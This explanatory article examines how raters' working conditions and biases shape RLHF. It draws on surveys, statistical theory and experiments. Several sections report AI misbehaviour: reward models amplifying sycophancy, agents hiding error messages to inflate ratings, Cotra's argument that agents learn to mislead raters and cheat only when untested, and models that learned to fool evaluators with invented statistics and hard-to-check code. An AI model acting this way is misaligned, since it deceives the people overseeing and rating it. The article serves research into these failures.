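GlobalLogic's raters were originally supposed to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or mathematics. In December 2024, the news site TechCrunch reported that this had changed. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes both versions of the guidelines. Under the new guidelines, raters "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note saying that they lacked knowledge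 of the subject. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a consent form.

One contractor objected that skipping was meant to pass the task to someone better qualified. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. A company spokesperson added that the change should not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, since raters were judging only the parts they understood.

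Google's answer is reasonable for some judgments, since a rater doesn't need medical training to notice that a list of side effects is hard to read. It works less well when the rater has to give one overall verdict. Suppose one answer is well organised but gives a dangerous dose of a blood-pressure drug, while the other is untidy but correct. A rater who can judge only the layout will prefer the dangerous answer. The note could prevent harm if Google discounts the rating or sends the answers to a doctor, but Google did not say what it does with the notes.

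### The union's survey

The broadest recent account is *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity. The union represents workers at Google's parent company and belongs to the Communications Workers of America, and TechEquity campaigns on economic fairness in the technology industry. The two organisations surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Most respondents were connected with contracting companies rather than with the developers that used their work. They named 28 such companies, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Some respondents moderated or wrote content instead of rating AI answers.

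Of the 160 raters surveyed, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for tasks. Over half of that group, or somewhat more than a third of all respondents, felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them up to someone else because the time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. Skipping a task protects the quality of the rating if another worker has the time or knowledge to do it properly, so a rule against skipping removes that protection.

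The survey's most quoted figure is that 87% of respondents were "regularly" assigned tasks for which they had not had adequate training. The detailed answers are more varied:

| How often a respondent got a task without adequate training | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Several times a day | 20% |
| Several times a week | 26% |
| At least once a month | 37% |
| Never | 13% |

The 87% appears to include everyone who did not answer "never", even people who had such a task only once a month. The share who had one at least several times a week, 46%, is a better measure of a persistent problem and is still large. Asked about the training they did get, 15% called it highly effective, 49% moderately effective and 36% not effective.

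In interviews and written answers, raters described problems with their instructions. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using guidance documents that did not cover the range of AI responses the job involved. A fact checker in Florida described instructions that changed three or four times in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of poor or unusable work. A similar problem arose with OpenAI's 2019 summaries, where raters followed instructions that did not mention copying and rewarded a model that copied.

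Checks on raters could introduce errors too. A non-expert marked down an answer by a business expert who used to work for Outlier, Scale AI's platform for this kind of work. Managers suggested that the worker raise their average by doing more good tasks instead of appealing. That might restore the worker's score, but it would leave the non-expert's verdict in place.

The survey cannot show how common any of this is among raters in general. The organisers tested the questions on union members, then recruited respondents through social media and workers' own networks, and people with a grievance had more reason to answer. The organisers also had a cause to advance, and in the press release, Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), the union's president called on data workers to join its fight for better conditions.

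WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a much larger survey with a different mix of people. The academic Ter Hoeven studied over 5,000 people who do data work through online platforms. About 73% belonged to a group that often did it temporarily or sporadically, some of them as a pastime. In the union's survey, 45% had no other job. People who depend on the work are likely to be more affected by losing an hour's pay, and may also know the rules better.

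The accounts are stronger evidence that particular practices exist. Workers at different companies described strict time estimates, and the instructions Bloomberg saw in 2023 also included short deadlines.

### What an extra minute costs

How much a time limit makes raters hurry depends largely on whether they are paid for the extra minutes. One Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about having five minutes to check a YouTube video for rule violations, though the video might last three hours. Someone who took ten minutes would still be paid for five. At $14 an hour, the wage two Telus workers reported, taking ten minutes would reduce the worker's real wage to $7 an hour.

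The penalty was harsher on some Outlier projects, where a task that reached its maximum time expired and paid nothing. A rater who doubts an answer 58 minutes into a one-hour task can submit the doubtful rating and earn an hour's pay, or check it and risk losing all of that pay. The same worker described getting two hours to make an AI model fail, with no pay if it didn't. As the limit approaches, a worker has good reason to submit any failure that counts, however trivial.

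Companies can also measure speed across many tasks. A worker for Digitive, which supplied people to GlobalLogic, recalled that the manager of Google's rating projects told them, "get your times down or you won't have a job". The company was still trying to win the project. A slow rater could lose future work as well as the pay for one task. If the company bases its time estimates on how quickly people finished earlier tasks, raters who hurry to meet one estimate also shorten the next.

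Waiting for tasks adds to the pressure to work quickly, because raters who finish one task sooner can start another before the tasks run out. In the union's survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks to appear, and only 30% said they got paid when there were none.

Accuracy checks encourage raters to take more care, but may not encourage it enough. In the time budget above, ten more minutes would let a rater check 5 more claims and raise the chance of finding a single false one from 15% to 40%. If those minutes are unpaid, a rater who earns $15 an hour gives up $2.50 worth of time. Suppose auditors review one task in twenty and notice every error the rater missed. The extra care then lowers the rater's chance of getting caught by only 1.25 percentage points (25 ÷ 20), so it is financially worthwhile only if getting caught would cost the rater more than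 $200.

An unpaid week's suspension would cost the typical respondent more than that, or $435 at the survey's medians of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week. But the threat works only if a missed error is likely to lead to a suspension and the rater knows it. The timer is easy to understand, whereas only 14% of respondents said that the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear.

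How raters work depends on more than money. Stackhouse said most raters were as accurate as they could be in the time they had, and many of the survey's respondents took pride in their work. When these respondents work past the paid time, they may be taking extra care without pay. Stress could also shift their ratings in one direction, but we can't test that hypothesis with these accounts.

### Higher pay, shorter tasks

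Developers now recruit specialists at much higher rates than Stackhouse and the Telus workers reported. Simple tasks pay $12 to $25 an hour, while licensed professionals earn $75 to $200, according to Mercor figures cited in Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* ("How much doctors and lawyers earn training AI"). PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* gives the highest advertised rate, for civil rights attorneys.

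Rates also depend heavily on where people live and what they do. The researcher Julián Posada found that Outlier advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). All of these are advertised rates, and unpaid time can make the actual hourly wage much lower.

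A communications expert on a higher rate still lost work and pay. She spoke to bianet, an independent Turkish news site, in October 2026 under the name Victoria. A company that supplies workers to AI developers had placed her on a project for a leading laboratory. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time for each task, and she got no pay for tasks that ran over. The number of people on the project tripled, and new tasks disappeared within seconds. Victoria had been billing 20 hours a week, but billed only 3 hours in total over her last two weeks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changing guidelines.

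She is a single anonymous source, but others have told similar stories. According to Infobae, the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 platform workers, and nearly all described growing demands, less time per task and falling pay. One designer labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project ended. Days later, the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour.

Higher-paid raters also give up more when they work unpaid past a time limit to do a task carefully. At Mercor's stated average of $111 an hour, a specialist who works 20 extra minutes gives up $37 worth of time, compared with $5 for someone paid $15 an hour.

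Some workers have taken complaints about pay to court. Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims in California over unpaid wages and expenses. They deny breaking the law and maintain that the workers were independent contractors. A lawsuit in Texas accuses Mercor of setting rates, controlling hours, monitoring screens and deducting hours before paying. Neither case has established how the companies treated their workers or measured the quality of the ratings.

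### Asking an AI, or not trying

Raters can save time or effort by having an AI model do the judging. OpenAI prohibits its contractors, including those on Project Lily, from doing this. Two of the three who spoke to Cox in September 2026 said that people had lost their places on projects for using AI. One said that colleagues used it "all the time", according to International Business Times Australia, but nobody has published a count.

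A former contractor shared what they described as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They said they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the job. They didn't blame a timer, so this account is better evidence of tedium than of time pressure. Mercor said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. OpenAI did not reply publicly in detail.

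Auditors on these projects look for repetitive phrases, heavy use of dashes and unusually fast work. Speed would be a poor clue on a project with tight time limits, because honest raters have to work fast too.

By contrast, Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater on Google's products and a union member, said managers told raters to ask Gemini when they didn't know something, instead of spending an hour on their own research. He believed the aim was to collect as many ratings as possible. AWU-CWA and TechEquity took his account from an interview with the media organisation More Perfect Union.

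Raters who use the same model can end up with a shared bias, an error that pushes many of them in the same direction, as the camera angle did with the robot hand. If fifty raters all ask Gemini for the year of a treaty and it gives the wrong one, they may all approve an answer with that mistake, whereas some would probably find the right year if they looked in different places.

Another contractor, who had worked for several firms, told Cox that they either chose answers at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst. "It does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse," they said. They had felt guilty at first, but doubted it mattered much when hundreds of other people were rating too.

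Deliberately bad choices do more damage than random ones. Suppose careful raters pick the better of two answers 80% of the time. If one rater in ten chooses at random, the overall share falls to 77%. If one in ten always picks the worse answer, it falls to 72%. In Bradley and Terry's formula, the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 1.39 to 1.21 in the first case and to 0.94 in the second. The better answer still comes out ahead, so the contractor was partly right. But many comparisons go to only one rater, so no other choice can offset a bad one.

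A developer has a good chance of finding such people by giving the same items to several raters. Two careful raters in this example would agree on 68% of items. Someone choosing at random would agree with a careful rater on 50%, and someone always choosing the worse answer would agree on only 20%. A rater who is careful in the morning and careless by the evening would be much harder to spot.

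## What theory says many ratings can and cannot reveal

Giving the same item to several raters can expose someone who answers carelessly, but not a mistake that most of them make. Researchers have used statistics and voting theory to explain why, and to work out what happens when a developer trains a model on such ratings.

### Errors that cancel and errors that remain

Suppose *N* raters score the same answer, and their considered judgement would be a score of *t*. Rater *i* actually gives the score

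$$x_i = t + b + e_i$$

where *b* is an error that all the raters share and *e<sub>i</sub>* is that rater's own error, which is zero on average. The average of all the scores is

$$\bar{x} = t + b + \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_N}{N}$$

If the raters' own errors are independent and each has variance σ², their sum has variance *N*σ², because the variances of independent quantities add. Dividing the sum by *N* divides its variance by *N*², which leaves σ²/*N*. Averaging the ratings of a hundred raters therefore reduces the typical size of this error to a tenth of its size with one rater. The shared error *b* stays the same size however many raters there are.

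Comparisons work in the same way. Suppose careful raters prefer the more accurate of two answers 60% of the time. Another 30% of the workforce is hurried and always picks the other answer, which is wrong but sounds confident. The accurate answer then wins 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 0%, or 42% of comparisons. Hiring more people from the same workforce only measures the 42% more precisely. If the developer takes a majority vote, more raters make the result worse:

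| Raters voting | Chance that the accurate answer wins if all are careful | Chance that it wins if 30% are hurried |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 42% |
| 25 | 85% | 21% |
| 101 | 98% | 5% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

The hurried raters do this damage because they all make the same mistake. If they chose at random, the accurate answer would win 57% of comparisons, and with enough raters the majority would pick it. When they all pick the wrong answer, one hurried rater in six is enough to reduce the accurate answer's share to 50%.

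Careful raters can share a bias too. Casper and colleagues note that raters looking for text that meets certain constraints may come to prefer evasive answers with little substance. If the task itself causes this preference, replacing the raters will not remove it.

### What a thousand ratings are worth

Correlation between raters' errors causes a different problem. It makes the average less precise than the number of raters suggests. Statisticians describe the loss with an effective sample size, the number of independent ratings that would give an equally precise average. If the errors of every two raters have correlation *r*, then

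$$N_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

The formula comes from adding up the errors again. The variance of their sum now includes *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *r*σ² each, in addition to the *N* variances of σ². Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average, (σ²/*N*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*), which is the same as for *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent raters.

| Correlation between raters' errors | 100 raters | 1,000 raters | 10,000 raters |
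|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.0 |

If raters' errors have a correlation of 0.1, no number of raters is worth more than 10 independent ones. Dividing the work among separate groups helps. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200 are worth about 48 independent raters if errors have a correlation of 0.1 within each group and none between groups. A developer might reduce the correlation between groups by hiring through several companies that train their raters separately. Nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters, so these values are only illustrations.

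A large effective sample size does not rule out bias. In the example with hurried raters, the wrong answer would still win 58% of comparisons even if every rating were independent.

### Stress as a possible source of bias

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that working conditions could bias ratings in one direction. They hypothesise that raters who are under sustained stress, or who have had long exposure to distressing material, come to favour answers that immediately validate a person's feelings and delay practical advice.

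If a fraction *f* of ratings comes from raters in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the validating answer by δ, that answer's overall share of the ratings rises by *f*δ. With *f* at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. A reward model fitted to those choices would score the validating answer 0.12 points higher than the other.

These numbers are hypothetical, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk collected no ratings to test the idea. The evidence of psychological strain they cite comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from comparing chatbot answers.

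The hypothesis makes testable predictions. The validating style should be strongest in answers to people in distress and weak in answers to neutral questions. A rater's preference for it should also grow with exposure to disturbing content, although checking this would require developers' private records. The hypothesis becomes less likely if ratings stay stable over time after researchers account for changes in topics, models and instructions. A warm chatbot is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the developer may have wanted a warm chatbot.

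### What a record of choices leaves out

Comparisons don't record how strongly raters prefer an answer, so they can mislead even when no rater makes a mistake. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer answer A, by 1 point each, while 40% strongly prefer answer B, by 10 points each. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1, or 3.4 points, but A wins 60% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks it first.

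If the minority preferred B by only 1 point, A would be better on average, but the recorded choices would be the same, so no analysis of them could tell the two cases apart.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this problem affects every method that learns only from comparisons. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a rating but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions they followed. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot advises American high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather read about things other than Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts students who need the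 money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that when ratings depend on hidden context, a reward model fitted with Bradley and Terry's formula ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other answers. The proof assumes that the data is unlimited, that every pair of answers is compared equally often, and that the reward model can represent any set of scores.

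Borda counts can reverse a majority preference. Add an answer C to the example, and suppose that the 60% rank the answers A, B, C while the 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. A developer can therefore change the winner just by changing which other answers it includes. OpenAI's unsystematic choice of summaries in 2020 may have affected its reward model's rankings in this way.

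Raters can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B would win only 40% of its comparisons against each rival, and A would rank first again.

Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the reward model ranks answers by their average value if the hidden influences add independent random errors with the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for every answer. Problems arise when an influence matters more for some answers than for others, as family income does for advice about grants.

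### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed that a reward model predict how likely each possible score is for an answer, instead of predicting a single score. They call this distributional preference learning. One version predicts an average and a variance, and another assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. A wide spread of scores is a sign to the developer that something hidden affects how people judge the answer.

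The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's comparisons from 2022. Some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, and the researchers mixed the two sets without labeling them for the reward model. In the version with an average and a variance, the text of the replies accounted for 53% of the variation in predicted scores for the mixed data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness comparisons alone and 77% for the harmlessness comparisons alone. The lower figure for the mixed data showed that the method had detected a hidden factor in the raters' choices.

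The researchers then gave reward models pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of prompts. Models that predicted a range of scores for each reply did so for 30% to 32% of prompts when the researchers used the models' usual scores. When the researchers instead used a pessimistic score from near the bottom of each range, the rate fell to 13% for the better of these models. That model correctly predicted which reply raters found more helpful 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. These results come from reward models, not from a chatbot trained with them.

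A range of scores can reveal disagreement, but it can't show how much the outvoted raters care. Meta's raters gave some of that information by marking how much better one answer was than another, though one rater's "significantly better" may be another's "slightly better". A range also wouldn't reveal a bias that all the raters share, because their ratings would agree.

### When the score rises and quality falls

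A reward model makes some errors even when the ratings are accurate, because it learns from a limited number of ratings. Training then favours answers that the reward model scores too highly, which leads to over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its error-free comparisons, then optimised answers against a small model's score and scored the same answers with the large model. The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score first rose and then fell.

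One way they optimised answers was best-of-*n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The gain in the large model's score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \gamma d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and γ are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. If α is 1 and γ is 0.25, the gain peaks when *d* is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. By the time *d* reaches 4, the whole gain has disappeared.

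Luck is part of the explanation, since an answer can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model happens to overrate it. If quality and random error vary equally, only half of any extra score reflects better quality. But Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of random error would slow the improvement but never reverse it. The fall in quality must have another cause, such as errors that become larger on unusual answers.

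With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the small reward models did little better than chance. Above that number, all of them improved with more data. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't produce better answers at a given distance from the starting model, though the researchers cautioned that this might depend on their settings.

Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports over-optimisation in these methods too, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove it and may have made it worse.

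More comparisons bring slowly diminishing returns, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their model, the best possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Picking the best answer is like picking the highest of many random draws from a bell curve. The highest of *m* draws lies about √(2 ln *m*) standard deviations above the average, so each further improvement takes many more draws. If the number of comparisons is the limit and the gain is exactly proportional to √(ln *M*), going from a thousand comparisons to a million increases the gain by only 41%.

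The formula also suggests that developers should increase the allowed divergence and the number of comparisons together. Increasing only the divergence risks over-optimisation, and extra comparisons may add little if the divergence limit stays the same.

Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. Their formula accounted for about 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain. It still fitted well when random errors changed a third of the labels, though for the smallest model, growth proportional to ln *M* fitted slightly better. Because these errors were random, the experiment shows how quickly a reward model learns what its raters prefer on average. If the raters share a bias, the reward model also learns that bias more accurately as comparisons are added.

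### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

A modest bias in ratings can become a large one in a model's behaviour. In the example with hurried raters, the wrong answer wins 58% of comparisons, so Bradley and Terry's formula scores it 0.32 points above the accurate one. Training with a KL penalty of weight β would ideally multiply each answer's starting probability by *e*<sup>reward/β</sup> and then rescale the results to add up to 100%. If β is 0.1 and the two answers start out equally likely, the wrong one becomes 25 times as likely as the accurate one, so a model choosing only between these two would give the wrong one 96% of the time.

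Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used the same mathematics to study a starting model that sometimes agrees with a user's stated false belief and sometimes corrects it. They proved that training makes agreement more common exactly when agreement and *e*<sup>reward/β</sup> have a positive covariance across the starting model's answers, meaning they tend to be high together. With light training, agreement increases if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones.

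Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 points higher than every correction. Training with β at 0.5 raises agreement to 54%, and lowering β to 0.25 raises it to 76%. If agreeing answers instead scored 0.5 points lower, training with β at 0.5 would reduce agreement to 14%. A starting model that never agreed with the false belief would still never agree with it after training, since training can only amplify answers the model sometimes gives.

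Raters may prefer a correction to agreement in most pairings, yet the reward model trained on their choices can still give agreement a higher average score. For example, suppose ten agreeing answers are each compared with the same correction. Raters choose the correction over nine of them 55% of the time, but the tenth is so flattering that it beats the correction 95% of the time. The fitted scores of the agreeing answers would then average 0.11 points above the correction's score. Heavy training on these scores would make the flattering answer much more common.

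To see how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues added false beliefs to questions with known answers. A language model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt, and public reward models scored them. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of prompts. When the researchers used best-of-*n* sampling, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. The language model had been instructed to agree or to correct, so the percentage does not measure how often agreement would score higher on ordinary questions.

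Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to keep agreement at its starting rate. In the example where agreement scores 0.5 points too high, it would be 0.5 points. The developer would need a reliable way to detect such agreement, and the model could learn to exploit any mistakes the detector made. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty mathematically but did not train a model with it.

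They also conjecture that sycophancy is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because a person who holds a false belief may prefer an answer that matches it. If so, user feedback, such as thumbs-up clicks, would encourage sycophancy more than ratings from people who didn't write the questions.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object fooled raters because they couldn't see depth. Lang, Foote and colleagues studied the general case mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They assumed that raters are competent and consistent, and that the developer can collect unlimited comparisons. The raters' only limitation is that they don't see everything that happened, so they base their ratings on what they believe probably happened.

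Suppose an agent copies a company's files to a backup, and a complete backup is worth 10 points and an incomplete one 0. If the agent displays every error message and succeeds 80% of the time, its work is worth 8 points on average, and raters judge it correctly. If it instead hides the messages and skips a slow check, its success rate falls to 70%. But a rater who sees no error messages might think the backup has a 95% chance of being complete and value it at 9.5 points. Training on these ratings would favour hiding the messages, though the work is worth only 7 points on average. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, and it doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

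Raters can also distort training by undervaluing work they can't see. Suppose an agent's unseen work is worth 10 points, but raters value it at 6. If the agent spent some of its time writing progress reports, its work would be worth only 8 points, but raters would value it at 7. Training would favour the reports even though they make the result worse. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification.

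Their proof relies on a simple relationship:

$$\text{apparent value} = \text{true value} + \text{overestimation} - \text{underestimation}$$

Unless the same behaviour is both truly best and best in the eyes of raters, the behaviour that looks best has a lower true value but a higher apparent value than the one that is truly best. It must therefore involve more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

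Giving raters a better view would help, as it did with the robot hand. Lang and colleagues also explore correcting the ratings with a model of what raters believe, but that would require knowing how raters fill in what they can't see. The proof does not cover raters who see everything but have too little time to take it in, and Lang and colleagues leave that case to future work. Casper and colleagues count a limited view among the problems that better RLHF methods could address, but they consider it a fundamental limitation that people can be misled into giving good ratings.

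### An agent that aims for good ratings

In a 2022 essay, the researcher Ajeya Cotra argued that a sufficiently capable agent might learn to seek high ratings in general, instead of just picking up a few bad habits. She imagined a company that trains an agent for any research job a person can do at a computer. People and automatic measures supply the rewards, and the company takes only basic safety precautions. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

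1. An agent that can do such varied work will understand a great deal about the world, including how its developers train it and what raters tend to notice.
2. Raters have blind spots, so some misleading outputs get higher ratings than honest ones.
3. Training strengthens whatever earns more reward. An agent that misleads raters when it pays to do so will earn more than one that always does what they intend.
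4. Such an agent behaves well whenever people would catch it, so its good behaviour in tests does not show that it will behave well elsewhere.

Cotra concluded that companies racing to build such agents with only basic precautions would probably lose control of them. She presented these conditions as simplifying assumptions, not as a forecast.

Using many different raters may cancel out some of their individual biases, but not the ones they share. An agent could learn to exploit a shared bias with a tactic such as flattery, which works on nearly everyone. In the essay's *Appendices* (2022), Cotra accepts that using many different raters could make an agent less certain about what a rater wants, and so less manipulative, but the agent could still look for clues about who was rating it.

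She sees a similar weakness in adversarial training, in which developers put a model in situations designed to make it misbehave and penalise it when it does. Suppose the model gains 1 point by cheating when there is no trap and loses 20 when there is one. If it can't tell the difference, even one trap in every 20 opportunities would make it lose points on average by always cheating. But if it discovers a security flaw that its developers don't know about, they could not have used that flaw as a trap, so the model could exploit it without expecting a penalty. Adversarial training could therefore teach the model to cheat only when it is confident that nobody is testing it.

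### Replies to Cotra

Some machine-learning researchers rejected the assumption that this kind of training could produce an agent able to do all of scientific research. One put the chance at about zero, arguing that good human feedback on research is hard to get, rewards are rare and a single project can last a very long time. Other commenters answered that people could have made similar arguments about what language models would never do, and that in fields such as mathematics, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it.

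Developers have since got around part of the difficulty in programming and mathematics by using automatic checks, so the objection is less convincing there. It still has some force for work that only people can judge. But it mostly concerns how capable such an agent could become, and raters can reward a misleading answer from a much weaker model, as happened with the robot hand.

Other replies dispute that an agent would learn to seek ratings at all, because honesty might be easier to learn than keeping track of one set of beliefs while presenting another. Cotra thinks this could matter if honest and misleading agents earned nearly the same reward, but expects the misleading one to earn considerably more. Better ratings would reduce that difference, even if they couldn't eliminate it.

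An agent might also learn early in training that cheating is wrong and still refuse to cheat later, much as many adults won't steal even when nobody would catch them. Cotra replies that the agent could just as easily learn some other habit that happened to earn rewards early on, and that large rewards for deception would weaken an aversion to it. Nobody knows how closely an AI model's training resembles a person's upbringing, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

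Shapira and colleagues' mathematics raises another problem for Cotra's argument. Training can only strengthen behaviour that a model sometimes shows, so an agent that never tried to mislead raters would never be rewarded for it. Cotra's agent is creative and trains for a long time on many kinds of task, which makes it more likely to try at some point. Still, training may not find the strategy with the highest possible reward.

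Optimists also point out that trained models often behave better in new situations than theory would suggest. Cotra answers that models are surprisingly good at doing what would earn a high reward, which is what worries her. To change her mind, researchers would have to repeatedly and correctly predict that models would not use an ability that would earn them more reward. She wrote that the models of 2022 lacked the creativity and understanding of their situation to test her argument properly. Her case therefore rested mainly on reasoning, and experiments on weaker models could do little to refute it.

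Cotra still considers training an agent on human judgement safer than training it on a simple measure such as profit, since people can at least penalise obvious theft. In an undated call for research proposals, *Techniques for enhancing human feedback*, she suggests giving raters AI assistants that point out flaws in an answer, or splitting a hard judgement into easier questions. She also proposes training models on judgements people make after one minute, ten minutes and an hour, then testing whether the models can predict what people would conclude after five hours.

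## Controlled experiments on raters' errors

Mathematics can show how raters' errors would affect a model, but measuring those errors requires an experiment. In the most direct kind, researchers give raters limited time to judge answers whose correctness is already known, then count how many wrong answers the raters accept.

### Wrong answers that people accepted

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment of this kind on models before and after RLHF to test whether the training made answers more accurate or only more convincing.

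In the reading task, a model answered questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset in which three to five people with no time limit had settled the correct answers. In the programming task, a model wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

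Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters, and began by imitating examples of good answers. Wen and colleagues then trained them with three different rewards:

- For one version of the reading model, they fitted a reward model to people's judgements of answers and arguments on the same kind of question.
- For another version, they fitted it to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models.
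- For the programming model, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model. They rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

The two-test reward approximated people's verdicts reasonably well. Its correlation with them was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers hired through Upwork and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. Wen and colleagues had started with 45 readers and 20 students, and dropped those who did badly or carelessly in practice rounds. For each task, they sampled 250 questions and showed evaluators answers from before and after training, without saying which was which. Evaluators had 3 minutes to judge a reading answer, with the passage in front of them, and 10 minutes to judge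 a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading answer and $1.50 for a wrong one.

| Training | Rise in share of answers approved | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
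| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the rise.

Evaluators did not try less hard with the trained model. In the reading task, they used the full three minutes on answers from either version, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one, 558 seconds against 540. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the training, made more errors on the trained model's answers, so the rise in errors did not come from a few gullible people.

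Evaluators' written reasons suggest how the answers fooled them. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and then drifted into defending the other, which showed evaluators that it was wrong. After training, it consistently defended one answer, using invented statistics or selectively quoted passages. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, with fewer of the small named functions that help a reader find a mistake, so evaluators relied on running tests instead. One evaluator wrote four tests, saw the program pass them all, and was certain it was correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset.

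Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits, so their results show how people judge under short limits but not how many errors the limits caused. The three-minute reading limit was tight, since a 5,000-token passage has roughly 3,800 words and someone reading 250 words a minute would cover only about a fifth of it. Time pressure mattered less in training than in testing, because the people whose judgements shaped the first reward model had no time limit.

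Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards based on true correctness instead of an imitation of human judgement. Those models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that flawed rewards caused the other models to mislead evaluators, but it leaves open whether the flaws resembled those in a developer's own training.

### A dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the flaws did not resemble normal training. They had planned to build on the experiment and found problems when they went through its code.

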